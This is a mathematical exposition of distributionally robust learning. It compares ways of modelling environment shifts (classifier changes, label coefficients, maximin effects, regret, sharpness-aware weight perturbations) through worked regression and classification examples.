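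To get the transformation to the other side of $\Phi$, we need a matrix $A$ such that transforming the input has the same effect as multiplying the features by $A$:

$$\Phi(T(x))=A\,\Phi(x).$$

With a linear classifier, whose prediction is $w_0^\top\Phi(x)$, this gives

$$w_0^\top\Phi(T(x))=w_0^\top A\,\Phi(x)=(A^\top w_0)^\top\Phi(x),$$

so $w(e)=A^\top w_0$. In the scaling example, $A$ is the number $s$ and $w_0$ is 1. Convolutions provide a less trivial case. Away from the edges, shifting an image sideways shifts its convolutional features by the same amount, and $A$ is the matrix that performs the shift.

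But $A$ has to be the same for every $\Phi$ the learner may choose, which is very restrictive. Suppose there are two inputs, the learner may use any linear $\Phi$, and the environment doubles only the first input. Then $A$ must be 2 if $\Phi$ outputs the first input and 1 if it outputs the second, so no single $A$ works.

The same argument works for any matrix $M$ that transforms the inputs. The environment turns the feature $b^\top x$ into $b^\top Mx$, which must equal $a\,b^\top x$ with the same number $a$ for every $b$. Only multiples of the identity satisfy this, so if the learner may use every linear feature extractor, the only linear transformation that can be written as a change of classifier is a uniform rescaling of all inputs.

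This argument compares predictions, but Condition 2a compares only risks, so it can also hold in a few cases where the predictions differ. For example, reversing the sign of an input that is uncorrelated with the label and with every other input changes the predictions but leaves the squared-error risk of every linear predictor unchanged. The classifier 1 then represents the new environment correctly. Such cases are not very interesting, because the shift makes no difference to the learner.

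More shifts can be written as a change of classifier when the feature extractor is restricted. Suppose $\Phi$ can only weight each input separately, so that $\Phi(x)=(\phi_1x_1,\phi_2x_2)$, and $w_0=(1,1)$ adds the results. Multiplying the inputs by $m_1$ and $m_2$ multiplies the features by the same numbers, whatever $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are, so changing the classifier to $w(e)=(m_1,m_2)$ has the same effect. For example, reversing the sign of the second input corresponds to $w(e)=(1,-1)$.

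In a simple version of the cow and camel problem, the label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The animal's shape $x_1$ equals the label in 90% of the reference photographs, and the ground colour $x_2$ equals it in 95%, with errors that are independent given the label. A second environment reverses the sign of $x_2$. Under squared error, fitting the reference data gives weights of about 0.32 on shape and 0.67 on colour. With these weights, the risk is 0.14 on the reference data and 1.95 in the second environment.

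The average of the two risks is $\phi_1^2+\phi_2^2-1.6\phi_1+1$. Its lowest value is 0.36, at $\phi_1=0.8$ and $\phi_2=0$, where the two risks are equal. The larger risk is never below the average, so 0.36 is also the smallest possible worst-case risk. The minimax solution therefore ignores the colour of the ground when the photographs are held fixed and the adversary chooses between the classifiers $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

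These classifiers also require no extra data. The learner could already have chosen the composed predictor $\phi_1x_1-\phi_2x_2$ by reversing the sign of $\phi_2$. If the predicted class is the sign of the output, the composed predictors have the same VC dimension as the original ones, so the bound of Montasser and colleagues does not grow.

This works only if shape and colour have already been separated. Suppose instead that $\Phi$ outputs the single number $\phi_1x_1+\phi_2x_2$ and the classifier multiplies it by $w$. When $\phi_2=0$, reversing the colour has no effect, so $w$ must be 1. When $\phi_1=0$, reversing the colour reverses the prediction, so $w$ must be −1. The shift and the predictors are the same as before, but Condition 2a now fails because the classifier receives the sum instead of the two parts.

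Lai and Wang's condition must hold for all the candidate feature extractors that the theorem compares, including those that use the colour of the ground. They defend the original, weaker version by arguing that $\Phi$ is the invariant feature extractor they intend to learn, so it is reasonable for the environment to influence only $w$. That may well be true of the $\Phi$ at the end of successful training, but it need not be true of the other candidates. In the example, once $\phi_2$ is 0, the risk is the same in both environments and $w=1$ represents each of them.

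### Shifts that have no matching classifier

We can compare several simple shifts using one example. In the reference data, $y=x$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts $\phi x$ under squared error. Any added noise has mean 0 and is independent of $x$.

| Change to the reference data | Risk at $\phi$ | Multiplier $w$ with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| Input multiplied by $s$ | $(s\phi-1)^2$ | $w=s$ |
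| Sign of the label reversed | $(\phi+1)^2$ | $w=-1$ |
| 1 added to every input | $(\phi-1)^2+\phi^2$ | None |
| Noise of variance 1 added to the input | $(\phi-1)^2+\phi^2$ | None |
| Noise of variance 1 added to the label | $(\phi-1)^2+1$ | None |

If the environments are sites that use different sensors, a difference in gain can be written as a change of classifier, but a constant offset cannot. The model multiplies the offset by $\phi$, so its effect on the prediction depends on which $\phi$ the learner chooses. Reversing the labels can also be written as a change of classifier. The change-of-variables identity assumed that labels stay the same, though this is only a convenience.

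The case $\phi=0$ shows that label noise cannot be written as a change of classifier. There, $w\phi x$ predicts 0 for every input whatever the multiplier $w$, so its risk on the reference data is always 1. The risk in the noisy environment is 2, which no choice of $w$ can reproduce. More generally, if the classifiers are linear without an intercept, Condition 2a requires the mean squared label to be the same in every environment, because that is the zero predictor's risk. Lai and Wang's house-price experiment normalises prices within each year of construction. If this gives every year the same mean squared price, the data meet this requirement, though they could still fail Condition 2a for other reasons.

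Allowing an intercept has a strange effect on the label noise. The classifier that adds 1 to the feature predicts $\phi x+1$, and its risk on the reference data is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi x+1-x)^2\big]=(\phi-1)^2+1,$$

because $x$ has mean 0. This is exactly the risk in the noisy environment, so Condition 2a holds after all. Yet the two situations have little in common: in one the labels are unpredictable, and in the other every prediction is too high by 1. If the learner can also choose an intercept, it can subtract 1 and cancel the classifier's effect, which it could never do with real noise. No linear classifier with an intercept then satisfies the condition.

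When an environment changes how common each label is, there may be no classifier, linear or not, whose risk on the reference data equals the model's risk in that environment. Suppose 50% of the reference labels are 1 and the rest are 0, while in another environment only 20% are 1. A model with constant features that always predicts 0 has a squared-error risk of 0.2 in that environment. Any function of those features is also constant, and no constant has a risk below 0.25 on the reference data. The same problem occurs with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, where the best constant prediction has a risk of 0.500 in the environment and 0.693 on the reference data.

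Using the 20% data as the reference may not help. Suppose some feature extractor always outputs the correct label in both environments. Its risk is 0 in both, so the classifier must leave 0 and 1 unchanged. But then the constant prediction 0 has a risk of 0.2 on the reference data and 0.5 in the other environment.

One might conclude that the theorem is useless for most realistic shifts, but this would be too hasty, because Condition 2a is sufficient for the two worst-case risks to be equal and not necessary. Lai and Wang's own simulation is a good place to see why. A parameter $p_s$ controls the correlation between a spurious feature and the label, and they test on environments where it is 0.999, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.001. In a simplified version, the spurious feature is 1 or −1 and equals the label, also 1 or −1 with equal probability, with probability $p$. The risk of predicting $\phi$ times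 this feature is

$$\phi^2-2(2p-1)\phi+1.$$

If a classifier multiplies the feature by $w$ on reference data with probability $p_0$, its risk is $w^2\phi^2-2w(2p_0-1)\phi+1$. This equals the risk in an environment with probability $p$ for every $\phi$ only if $w$ is 1 or −1, so $p$ must be $p_0$ or $1-p_0$. If $p_0$ is 0.999, the multiplier −1 gives 0.001, but no multiplier gives 0.8 or 0.2. Going from 0.999 to 0.8 requires reversing the feature in only some photographs, but a multiplier changes it the same way in all of them.

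If the environments are otherwise the same, the environment with 0.8 is a mixture of those with 0.999 and 0.001, in proportions of about 80 to 20, and the environment with 0.2 is a mixture in the reverse proportions. Adding mixtures to a family of environments does not change its worst-case risk, so the classifiers 1 and −1 give the correct worst case over all four environments, even though no classifier corresponds to the environment with 0.8 or the one with 0.2.

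The same idea applies to two rows of the table. The risk with an offset of 1, or with input noise of variance 1, is exactly the average of the risks for $w=0$ and $w=2$. If environments corresponding to those two classifiers are already in the family, adding the offset or the noise doesn't change the worst-case risk. If they are not, a designer can still include both classifiers, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk but perhaps a more cautious model than necessary.

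### Letting the classifier depend on the features

One fix is to let the classifier depend on the features $\Phi$ as well as the environment $e$. For each $\Phi$ and $e$, we look for a classifier $w(e,\Phi)$ with $R(w(e,\Phi)\circ\Phi)=R(\Phi,e)$, and we collect the classifiers for each $\Phi$ in a set $\Omega(\Phi)$. The two worst-case risks are then equal at every $\Phi$ for which these classifiers exist, but the set of classifiers available to the adversary depends on the learner's choice of $\Phi$.

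If $\Phi$ multiplies the inputs by an invertible matrix $B$ and the environment multiplies them by $M$, then $A=BMB^{-1}$ has the required property, but it depends on $B$. In the example with shape and colour, suppose $\Phi$ outputs $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. Reversing the sign of the colour exchanges these outputs, so a classifier with weights $(u,v)$ must become one with weights $(v,u)$. If $\Phi$ outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead, the same environment turns $(u,v)$ into $(u,-v)$. An adversary who wants to reverse the colour by changing the classifier therefore has to know which features the learner has chosen.

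This dependence matters in training. Return to the environment that sets every label to 0, whose risk is $\phi^2$ and whose best solution is plainly $\phi=0$. One matching classifier on the reference data is $w=1/\phi-1$, since $w\phi-1=-\phi$. Suppose the learner computes this $w$, treats it as fixed while taking a gradient step on $(w\phi-1)^2$, and then computes it again. The gradient it uses is

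$$2w(w\phi-1)=2\phi-2,$$

while the true gradient of the risk is $2\phi$. At $\phi=0.5$ they have opposite signs. With small steps from any positive starting point, the learner approaches $\phi=1$, where the risk is 1, instead of the solution at 0. The risks were equal at every step, but the learner ignored how its own move would change the classifier. Including that effect adds 2 to the gradient and corrects it.

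The repair fails completely at $\phi=0$, the point the learner is meant to find. The risk in the environment is 0 there, but every multiplier has a risk of 1 on the reference data, so $\Omega(\Phi)$ is empty.

Problems of this kind have been studied as min-max Stackelberg games. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) defines a game in which constraints limit the second player's moves according to the first player's move. The game reduces to an ordinary minimax problem when every combination of moves satisfies the constraints, as it would with a fixed $\Omega$. In *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, Goktas and Greenwald (2021) remarked that most research had concerned fixed sets of moves and that little was known about solving games where one player's options depend on the other's choice. They gave two methods that converge in polynomial time for a large class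 of such games, in which the objective is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one. Squared error with a linear classifier is generally outside this class because the adversary maximises over $w$, and the error is convex in $w$.

A designer could avoid a set that changes with $\Phi$ by giving the adversary every classifier that belongs to $\Omega(\Phi)$ for at least one $\Phi$. This fixed set gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk wherever matching classifiers exist, but the bound can be useless. In the example with zero labels, the classifiers $1/\phi-1$ for positive $\phi$ include every number greater than −1, so the adversary can make the risk arbitrarily large unless $\phi=0$. At $\phi=0$, the classifier formulation gives a risk of 1, but the true risk is 0.

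## Which other families of parameters can replace a family of environments?

Suppose the reference labels are $y=x$, with $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$, and another environment has the labels $y=3x$. A model that predicts $\phi x$ has a risk of $(\phi-3)^2$ there. As with label noise, no multiplier of $\phi$ can reproduce this risk on the reference data, because at $\phi=0$ the risk is 9 in this environment and 1 on the reference data. Yet the number 3 is all the learner needs to know about the environment.

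A parameter can replace an environment whenever the risk depends on the environment only through that parameter. If $R(f,e)=r(f,\theta_e)$ for every predictor $f$, the proof for classifiers still works with $\theta_e$ in place of $w(e)$. The parameter can be a classifier (as in Condition 2a), the coefficient that generates the labels, or a displacement of the model's own weights.

### Coefficients that generate the labels

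Let environment $e$ generate its labels as $y=x^\top b_e+\text{noise}$, where $x$ is a list of inputs and $b_e$ a list of coefficients. The noise has mean 0 and variance $\sigma_e^2$ and is uncorrelated with the inputs. A learner who predicts $x^\top\beta$ makes the error $x^\top(b_e-\beta)+\text{noise}$. When we square this and take the expectation, the cross term vanishes:

$$R_e(\beta)=(\beta-b_e)^\top\Sigma_e(\beta-b_e)+\sigma_e^2,\qquad \Sigma_e=\mathbb{E}_e[xx^\top].$$

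With a single input, $\Sigma_e$ is just the mean of $x^2$. If all environments share the same $\Sigma$ and the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, only $b_e$ distinguishes them, so

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R_e(\beta)=\max_{b\in B}\,(\beta-b)^\top\Sigma(\beta-b)+\sigma^2,$$

where $B$ is the set of coefficients. The adversary still changes the labels here, and only the distribution of the inputs stays fixed.

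The first term on the right is a squared distance between $\beta$ and $b$. The minimax solution is therefore the centre of the smallest ball containing all the coefficients, with distances measured using $\Sigma$. For a single input with $\Sigma=1$ and coefficients 1 and 3, the solution is $\beta=2$, and its risk is 1 above the noise in both environments.

The minimax solution changes if the inputs are more spread out in one environment. Suppose $\Sigma$ is 9 in the environment with coefficient 1 and still 1 in the environment with coefficient 3. Without noise, the risks are $9(\beta-1)^2$ and $(\beta-3)^2$, so the minimax solution is $\beta=1.5$, with a worst-case risk of 2.25. A learner who looked only at the coefficients would still choose $\beta=2$, which has a risk of 9 in the first environment.

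### Maximin effects

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, study data in which the coefficients may change over time or between sources. They want one linear model that works throughout, and they note that there are two natural ways to define its worst case. One is the largest squared error, as above. The other is the smallest explained variance, which measures how much better the model does than a prediction of 0:

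$$V(\beta,b)=\mathbb{E}[y^2]-\mathbb{E}[(y-x^\top\beta)^2]=2\beta^\top\Sigma b-\beta^\top\Sigma\beta.$$

These criteria agree on a single environment, because $\mathbb{E}[y^2]$ does not depend on $\beta$, but they can disagree over several environments, because $\mathbb{E}[y^2]$ may differ between them. The two candidate solutions compare as follows when the coefficients are 1 and 3, $\Sigma=1$ and there is no noise.

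| $\beta$ | Squared error, $b=1$ | Squared error, $b=3$ | Explained variance, $b=1$ | Explained variance, $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Minimising the largest squared error gives $\beta=2$. In the environment where the coefficient is 1, this model does no better than always predicting 0. Maximising the smallest explained variance gives $\beta=1$, which does better than predicting 0 in both environments but has a squared error of 4 where the coefficient is 3.

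Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the $\beta$ that maximises the smallest explained variance the maximin effect. Their main theorem is that, if $\Sigma$ is invertible, the maximin effect is the point of the coefficients' convex hull closest to the origin, where the squared length of $b$ is $b^\top\Sigma b$. For example, if the coefficients are 1 and 3, their convex hull is the interval $[1, 3]$ and the maximin effect is 1.

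To see why, let $b^*$ be this closest point. Because $V$ is linear in $b$, its minimum over the coefficients equals its minimum over their convex hull, so we may let the adversary choose any point $b$ of the hull. Suppose the learner chooses $\beta=b^*$. Moving from $b^*$ a short way towards $b$ stays inside the hull and so cannot bring us closer to the origin, which requires $b^{*\top}\Sigma b\ge b^{*\top}\Sigma b^*$. It follows that $V(b^*,b)\ge b^{*\top}\Sigma b^*$ for every $b$ in the hull. No other choice guarantees as much, because the adversary can answer with $b^*$ itself, and

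$$V(\beta,b^*)=b^{*\top}\Sigma b^*-(\beta-b^*)^\top\Sigma(\beta-b^*)$$

is largest at $\beta=b^*$.

For explained variance, a point in the hull of the coefficients can represent a mixture of environments. If we mix environments with coefficients 1 and 3 in equal parts, the explained variance is the same as in an environment with coefficient 2. The squared error, however, is $(\beta-2)^2+1$ in the mixture and $(\beta-2)^2$ in an environment with coefficient 2. The disagreement between the two mixed environments acts like additional noise, which explained variance ignores.

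In the paper's two-dimensional example, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the first coefficient is always 1, and the second varies uniformly between −4 and 6. Least squares on the pooled data gives $\beta=(1,1)$, whose explained variance in each environment is twice that environment's second coefficient and so ranges from −8 to 12. The maximin effect is $(1,0)$, which drops the input whose effect changes sign and has an explained variance of exactly 1 in every environment. The pooled model is better on average, with a mean explained variance of 2.

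A predictor of this kind may be preferable when the pooled data favour one period. Meinshausen and Bühlmann predicted the next minute's return on the euro-dollar exchange rate from 60 recent returns of twelve financial instruments, with over half a million training observations. Least squares did well early in the training period, but its performance then declined and was much worse on later test data. They also fitted a model that maximised the smallest explained variance across three consecutive blocks of the training data. This model's performance was steadier over the training period and similar on the test data.

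If the hull contains the origin, the maximin effect is 0. For example, with coefficients −1 and 3, every positive $\beta$ does worse than predicting 0 in the first environment, and every negative $\beta$ does worse in the second, so the maximin solution is to predict 0. Minimizing the worst-case squared error instead gives $\beta=1$, which has an error of 4 in both environments, even though predicting 0 has an error of only 1 in the first. The paper treats a maximin effect of 0 as a warning that ordinary regression may mislead.

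It also presents the maximin effect as robust, because adding a coefficient to the family enlarges the hull, which can't move the hull's nearest point farther from the origin. Adding 100 to the coefficients 1 and 3 leaves the maximin effect at 1 but moves the minimax squared error solution from 2 to 50.5. This robustness protects the learner only against added coefficients that are too large. Adding a faulty environment with a coefficient of −0.1 reduces the maximin effect to 0, so the learner discards an input that was useful in every other environment.

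### Estimating a maximin effect

In practice we have to estimate the coefficients. *Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2018), short for "maximin aggregating", proposes fitting a regression separately in each group of data and then averaging the fits, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. The method chooses the weights that minimize the mean square of the combined model's fitted values. This is the theorem with estimates substituted for the true coefficients.

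Choosing weights that make the fitted values small preserves an effect that every group shares. Suppose the estimated coefficients are $(1,2)$ in one group and $(1,-1)$ in the other, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. Any weighted average has 1 as its first coefficient. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 bring the second coefficient to 0, so the combined model is $(1,0)$, whereas a plain average would give $(1,0.5)$. The groups can be fitted in parallel, and finding the weights involves only one unknown per group.

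Requiring a shared $\Sigma$ is often unrealistic, since hospitals differ in their patients as well as in how symptoms relate to diagnoses. In *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, Guo (2020) fixes the input distribution at that of a target population, such as a new hospital that has patient records but no diagnoses yet. The adversary chooses the relation between inputs and labels in that population, which can be one source's or a mixture of the sources'. The sources may have different input distributions, because only the target's $\Sigma$ enters the criterion. The target's inputs play the same role as the reference data in the classifier formulation, except that they have no labels.

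The distribution of the target's inputs can change the maximin effect even if no coefficient changes. Suppose the two sources have coefficients $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the target's two inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the maximin effect is $(0.4,0.8)$. If the second input has variance 4 instead, the maximin effect is $(1,0.5)$.

This approach depends on the linear model being correct in every source. If the true relation is curved, the best straight line depends on where the inputs lie, so a coefficient that Guo estimates at an old hospital may not describe the same relation at the new one.

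The weights are also hard to estimate precisely. With two sources, write $\Gamma_{jk}=b_j^\top\Sigma b_k$. The weight on the first source is

$$\frac{\Gamma_{22}-\Gamma_{12}}{\Gamma_{11}+\Gamma_{22}-2\Gamma_{12}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. For the coefficients 1 and 3 the formula gives 1.5, so the weight is 1. Near a cutoff the estimation error no longer has a bell-shaped distribution, and if the two sources are nearly alike the denominator is close to 0, so small errors in it matter a great deal. Guo shows that confidence intervals based on a normal distribution can then contain the true value less often than they should. He instead samples many plausible weights, computes an interval for each and takes the union.

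### What should be subtracted from the risk?

Guo also notes that the maximin effect solves an ordinary worst-case problem with the loss $(y-x^\top\beta)^2-y^2$. The two criteria therefore differ in what they subtract from each environment's risk before comparing environments. A third criterion, regret, subtracts the lowest risk attainable in the environment. In the regression model this is $\sigma_e^2$, attained at $\beta=b_e$, so the regret is $(\beta-b_e)^\top\Sigma_e(\beta-b_e)$.

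Noise variance cancels from both the regret and the explained variance, which relaxes the condition for replacing environments with coefficients. Suppose the environment with coefficient 1 has a noise variance of 5 and the one with coefficient 3 has none. The squared errors are $(\beta-1)^2+5$ and $(\beta-3)^2$. The first is at least 5 for every $\beta$, and the second is only 4 at $\beta=1$, so the noise moves the minimax squared error solution from 2 to 1. The minimax regret solution stays at 2.

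| Criterion | Subtracted from the risk | $\beta$ without noise | $\beta$ with noise 5 at $b=1$ | What the environments must share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Nothing | 2 | 1 | $\Sigma$ and noise variance |
| Regret | Lowest attainable risk | 2 | 2 | $\Sigma$ |
| Explained variance | Risk of predicting 0 | 1 | 1 | $\Sigma$ |

Squared error and explained variance both give 1 in the noisy case, but for unrelated reasons. As the noise variance rises from 0 to 4, the squared error solution moves gradually from 2 to 1, while the maximin effect stays at 1.

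Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe their criterion as a form of minimax regret with the zero prediction as the baseline. This baseline is the same in every environment, whereas regret usually compares the learner with the best model for each environment. They also considered other shared baselines and found that one inside the convex hull of the coefficients makes the problem trivial. For example, if the coefficients are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 2, any other $\beta$ does worse than the baseline in one of the environments, so the best choice is 2.

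*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* gives an example with a range of noise levels. The labels are 0 or 1, the probability of a 1 lies anywhere between 1/2 (the noisiest case) and 1, and the learner predicts one number under squared error. Minimising the worst-case risk gives the prediction 1/2, with a regret of up to 1/4, while minimising the worst-case regret gives 3/4, with a regret of at most 1/16.

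Agarwal and Zhang also find that their estimator has a statistical advantage. If the model class is convex, the loss is squared error, and the ratio of each test density to the training density is bounded, its regret guarantee approaches its limit at a rate of $1/n$ in the number of examples $n$. They prove that the worst-case risk of the usual estimator cannot in general approach its optimum faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

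They acknowledge a weakness of regret and give an example in which worst-case risk seems the better criterion. Three models have risks of 0, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5 in one environment, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in the other. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5, so minimax regret selects the second model. Compared with the third model, its risk is barely lower in the first environment and 0.5 higher in the second. Minimax regret gives too much weight to the first model, which does poorly in the second environment but whose zero risk in the first sets a standard that no balanced model can meet.

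Classifiers can still replace environments when we use regret instead of risk. Under Condition 2a, the risks are equal for every $\Phi$, so the lowest attainable risks are equal, and so are the regrets.

### Perturbing the model's own weights

The coefficients in the regression model describe the data, but we can translate them into changes to the model. Let the reference environment have coefficients $b_0$. With shared $\Sigma$ and noise variance,

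$$R_e(\beta)=R_0(\beta+b_0-b_e).$$

Changing the labels therefore has the same effect on the risk as keeping them unchanged and adding $b_0-b_e$ to the learner's weights $\phi$. For the environment with labels $y=3x$ at the start of this section, we add −2 to $\phi$. Because this change is additive, no multiplier could reproduce it.

A popular training method already guards against additive changes to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, solves

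$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|a\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+a),$$

where $L$ is the average training loss, $\theta$ contains all the weights of the model, and the radius $\rho$ limits the perturbation $a$. The sharpness at $\theta$ is the amount by which the worst perturbation raises the loss. It is small at a flat minimum, where the loss stays low nearby, and large at the bottom of a narrow valley. Finding the exact maximum is too expensive for a large network, so SAM takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one.

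Foret and colleagues, who introduced SAM, wanted models that perform better on new data from the same source. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *GA-SAM*, argue that it also guards against distribution shift. Let $\theta_0$ minimise the training loss $L_0$, and let $\theta_e$ be a nearby minimum of the loss $L_e$ under a shifted distribution. Their theorem says that near these minima

$$L_e(\theta)\approx L_0(\theta+\theta_0-\theta_e)+\big[L_e(\theta_e)-L_0(\theta_0)\big].$$

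The proof moves one loss surface sideways until the two minima coincide. Both gradients are zero at that point, so to second order the surfaces can differ only in height and curvature. The paper assumes that the two distributions are close, that the loss is strongly convex in a region containing both minima, and that its second derivatives change gradually. Under these assumptions, the difference in curvature is small compared with the curvature, so the paper ignores the difference. Because the shift is not known in advance, the paper then lets the displacement $\theta_0-\theta_e$ range over a ball, which gives the SAM objective.

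### When does a shift only move the minimum?

The approximation is exact if the loss is quadratic and the shift changes neither its curvature nor its lowest value. For example, if $L_0(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2$ and the environments move the minimum by up to 0.5 in either direction, the worst loss over environments at $\theta=0$ is $\tfrac12(0.5)^2=0.125$. SAM with a radius of 0.5 gives the same value, since the worst perturbation moves the weight to 0.5 or −0.5.

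If the shift also doubles the curvature, the true worst-case loss at $\theta=0$ is 0.25. SAM still gives 0.125, because it perturbs the weights on the training loss, which doesn't depend on the curvature after the shift.

In the scaling example the error is larger. The risk in environment $s$ is $(s\phi-1)^2=s^2(\phi-1/s)^2$, so the rescaling moves the minimum to $1/s$ and multiplies the curvature by $s^2$. If we treated each environment as only a displacement, we would choose $\phi=1.25$, midway between the minima at 0.5 and 2. The risk at $s=2$ would then be 2.25, compared with 0.36 at the true solution, $\phi=0.8$. A multiplier represents this shift exactly and an additive perturbation does not, but the reverse holds for the labels $y=3x$.

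The lowest values of the losses also matter. Zhang, Luo and colleagues treat the term in square brackets as a constant, which is harmless for a single shifted distribution because the term does not depend on $\theta$. But it does depend on the environment, so it can determine which environment is worst when the maximum is over several. In the noisy regression example, suppose the training data have a coefficient of 2 and the perturbations are 1 and −1. The worst perturbed training loss is lowest at $\beta=2$ however much noise the environment with coefficient 1 has, whereas the minimax squared error solution moved to 1. SAM's choice agrees with minimax regret, as expected, because moving $L_e(\theta_e)$ to the left side of the theorem turns that side into the regret. The theorem therefore supports SAM better as a way to limit regret than as a way to limit worst-case risk.

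In the exact case, the worst perturbed loss for $\tfrac12\theta^2$ is $\tfrac12(|\theta|+0.5)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=0$, the same point that ordinary training would find. The minimum stays in the same place for any quadratic loss with a single minimum and any set of perturbations symmetric about zero. SAM can choose a different model only when the loss has a less regular shape, such as several minima of different widths.

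### Is a flat minimum safer under a shift?

Suppose a network can end up in either of two valleys, one with curvature 1 and a lowest loss of 0.1, the other with curvature 10 and a lowest loss of 0. The second valley minimizes the ordinary training loss. With a perturbation radius of 0.5, the worst perturbed losses at the two minima are 0.225 and 1.25, so the first valley is better under SAM's objective. It is the right choice if a shift would move both minima by up to 0.5.

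But a given shift will usually not move them equally far. Zhang, Luo and colleagues derive a formula for the displacement that contains the inverse of the curvature, so the same push on the gradient moves a sharp minimum less. We can see the effect by estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution with known standard deviation $s$ by maximum likelihood. The loss has curvature $1/s^2$. If the true mean then moves by half a standard deviation, the expected loss at the old estimate rises by

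$$\frac{(0.5s)^2}{2s^2}=0.125,$$

whatever $s$ is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is also 0.125 for every $s$, so these shifts are equally large in that sense. SAM with a radius of 0.5 reports a rise of 0.125 for $s=1$ and of 12.5 for $s=0.1$. It makes the sharp minimum look a hundred times more vulnerable to a shift that does the same damage to both.

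The paper's own method, GA-SAM, partly corrects this by giving each group of weights a radius inversely proportional to the typical size of its gradients. In the Gaussian example this makes the radius proportional to $s$, so if we set it to 0.5 at $s=1$, it is 0.05 at $s=0.1$, and the reported rise is 0.125 in both cases. But the correction weakens the paper's explanation of why flat minima generalise better, because flatness makes no difference in this example once the radius scales with the size of the shift.

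Perturbing weights can also guard against shifts very different from those in the theorem. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) distinguish SAM, which is robust to changes in the weights, from methods that are robust to changes in the distribution, and call the two approaches orthogonal. Their own method is of the second kind and gives more weight to training examples with high loss. They cite a result that, for a small enough set of distributions around the training data, the worst-case risk equals the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, up to a small remainder.

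The standard deviation and the sharpness can be very different. Take the two data points $x=1$ and $x=-1$ with $y=x$, and the prediction $\phi x$. At $\phi=0.8$ each point has a squared error of 0.04, so reweighting them cannot change the risk. But perturbing $\phi$ by −0.5 raises the risk to 0.49. That is the risk the model would have if the labels were $y=1.3x$, or on the other side of it, if they were

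The labels $y=0.3x$ with added noise of variance 0.24 have the same effect as the noiseless labels $y=1.5x$. Both change how the labels depend on the inputs, and no reweighting of the two points can produce either change. This is consistent with the displacement formula in *GA-SAM*, because both points fit perfectly at $\phi=1$, so their gradients there are zero and reweighting them does not move the minimum.

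### Distributions over models

In *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023) enlarge the family from single perturbed models to probability distributions over models. The learner chooses a distribution, and the adversary may replace it with any other within a Wasserstein distance of $\rho$ to maximize the expected loss on a fixed training set. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

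SAM is the special case in which the learner's distribution puts all its probability on one model and the adversary may not move any probability further than $\rho$. Spreading probability over several models then does not help the adversary, just as mixing environments does not raise the worst-case risk.

The limit on how far each bit of probability may move is essential. Suppose the learner chooses $\theta=0$ with the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, and only the average distance must stay within 0.5. The adversary can then leave 99% of the probability in place and move 1% by a distance of 50. This makes the expected loss 12.5, a hundred times the SAM loss. The adversary can raise the expected loss without limit by moving a smaller share of the probability a greater distance.

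Nguyen and colleagues reported better accuracy than SAM on two standard small-image datasets, for example 84.1% against 82.7% on CIFAR-100 with one large network. These comparisons used the ordinary test sets, so they measure generalisation to images similar to the training data. The construction does not link any model in the adversary's set to a particular environment, so a guarantee over those models does not carry over to environments.

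One experiment suggests that the link can be weak in practice. In *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained an image network (ResNet50) on several environments of TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, and tested it on one they had left out. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) did worse than ordinary training at every radius they tried.

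They attribute this to the network learning different environments at different speeds. SAM computes one perturbation from the pooled loss, so the environment with the largest gradient has the most influence on its direction. In the regression example with coefficients 1 and 3, the gradients at $\beta=1$ are 0 and −4, so the second environment alone determines which way SAM perturbs the weight. When computing the perturbation, their modified method gives less influence to environments with above-average loss, and they reported better results on several benchmarks. It still applies a single perturbation to all environments, whereas the equality for quadratic losses requires a separate displacement for each.

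## Why can either formulation serve as a training objective?

Condition 2a gives each environment its own classifier instead of one perturbation for all environments. Lai and Wang proved that, under this condition, the two worst-case risks are equal at every feature extractor $\Phi$, so the two formulations have the same minimum value and the same minimisers. Their objectives also have the same gradient at every $\Phi$, so gradient-based training can use either one.

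Suppose there are finitely many environments with smooth risks, and one of them, $e$, has a higher risk than all the others at $\Phi$. Then $e$ remains the worst environment after a small enough change in $\Phi$, so the gradient of the worst-case risk is the gradient of $R(\Phi,e)$. Under Condition 2a, $R(\Phi,e) = R(w(e)\circ\Phi)$ for every $\Phi$, so differentiating the right-hand side with $w(e)$ held fixed gives the same gradient. The learner can therefore find the worst classifier, treat it as a constant and take a gradient step on $\Phi$. This procedure failed in the earlier case because the matching classifier changed with $\Phi$.

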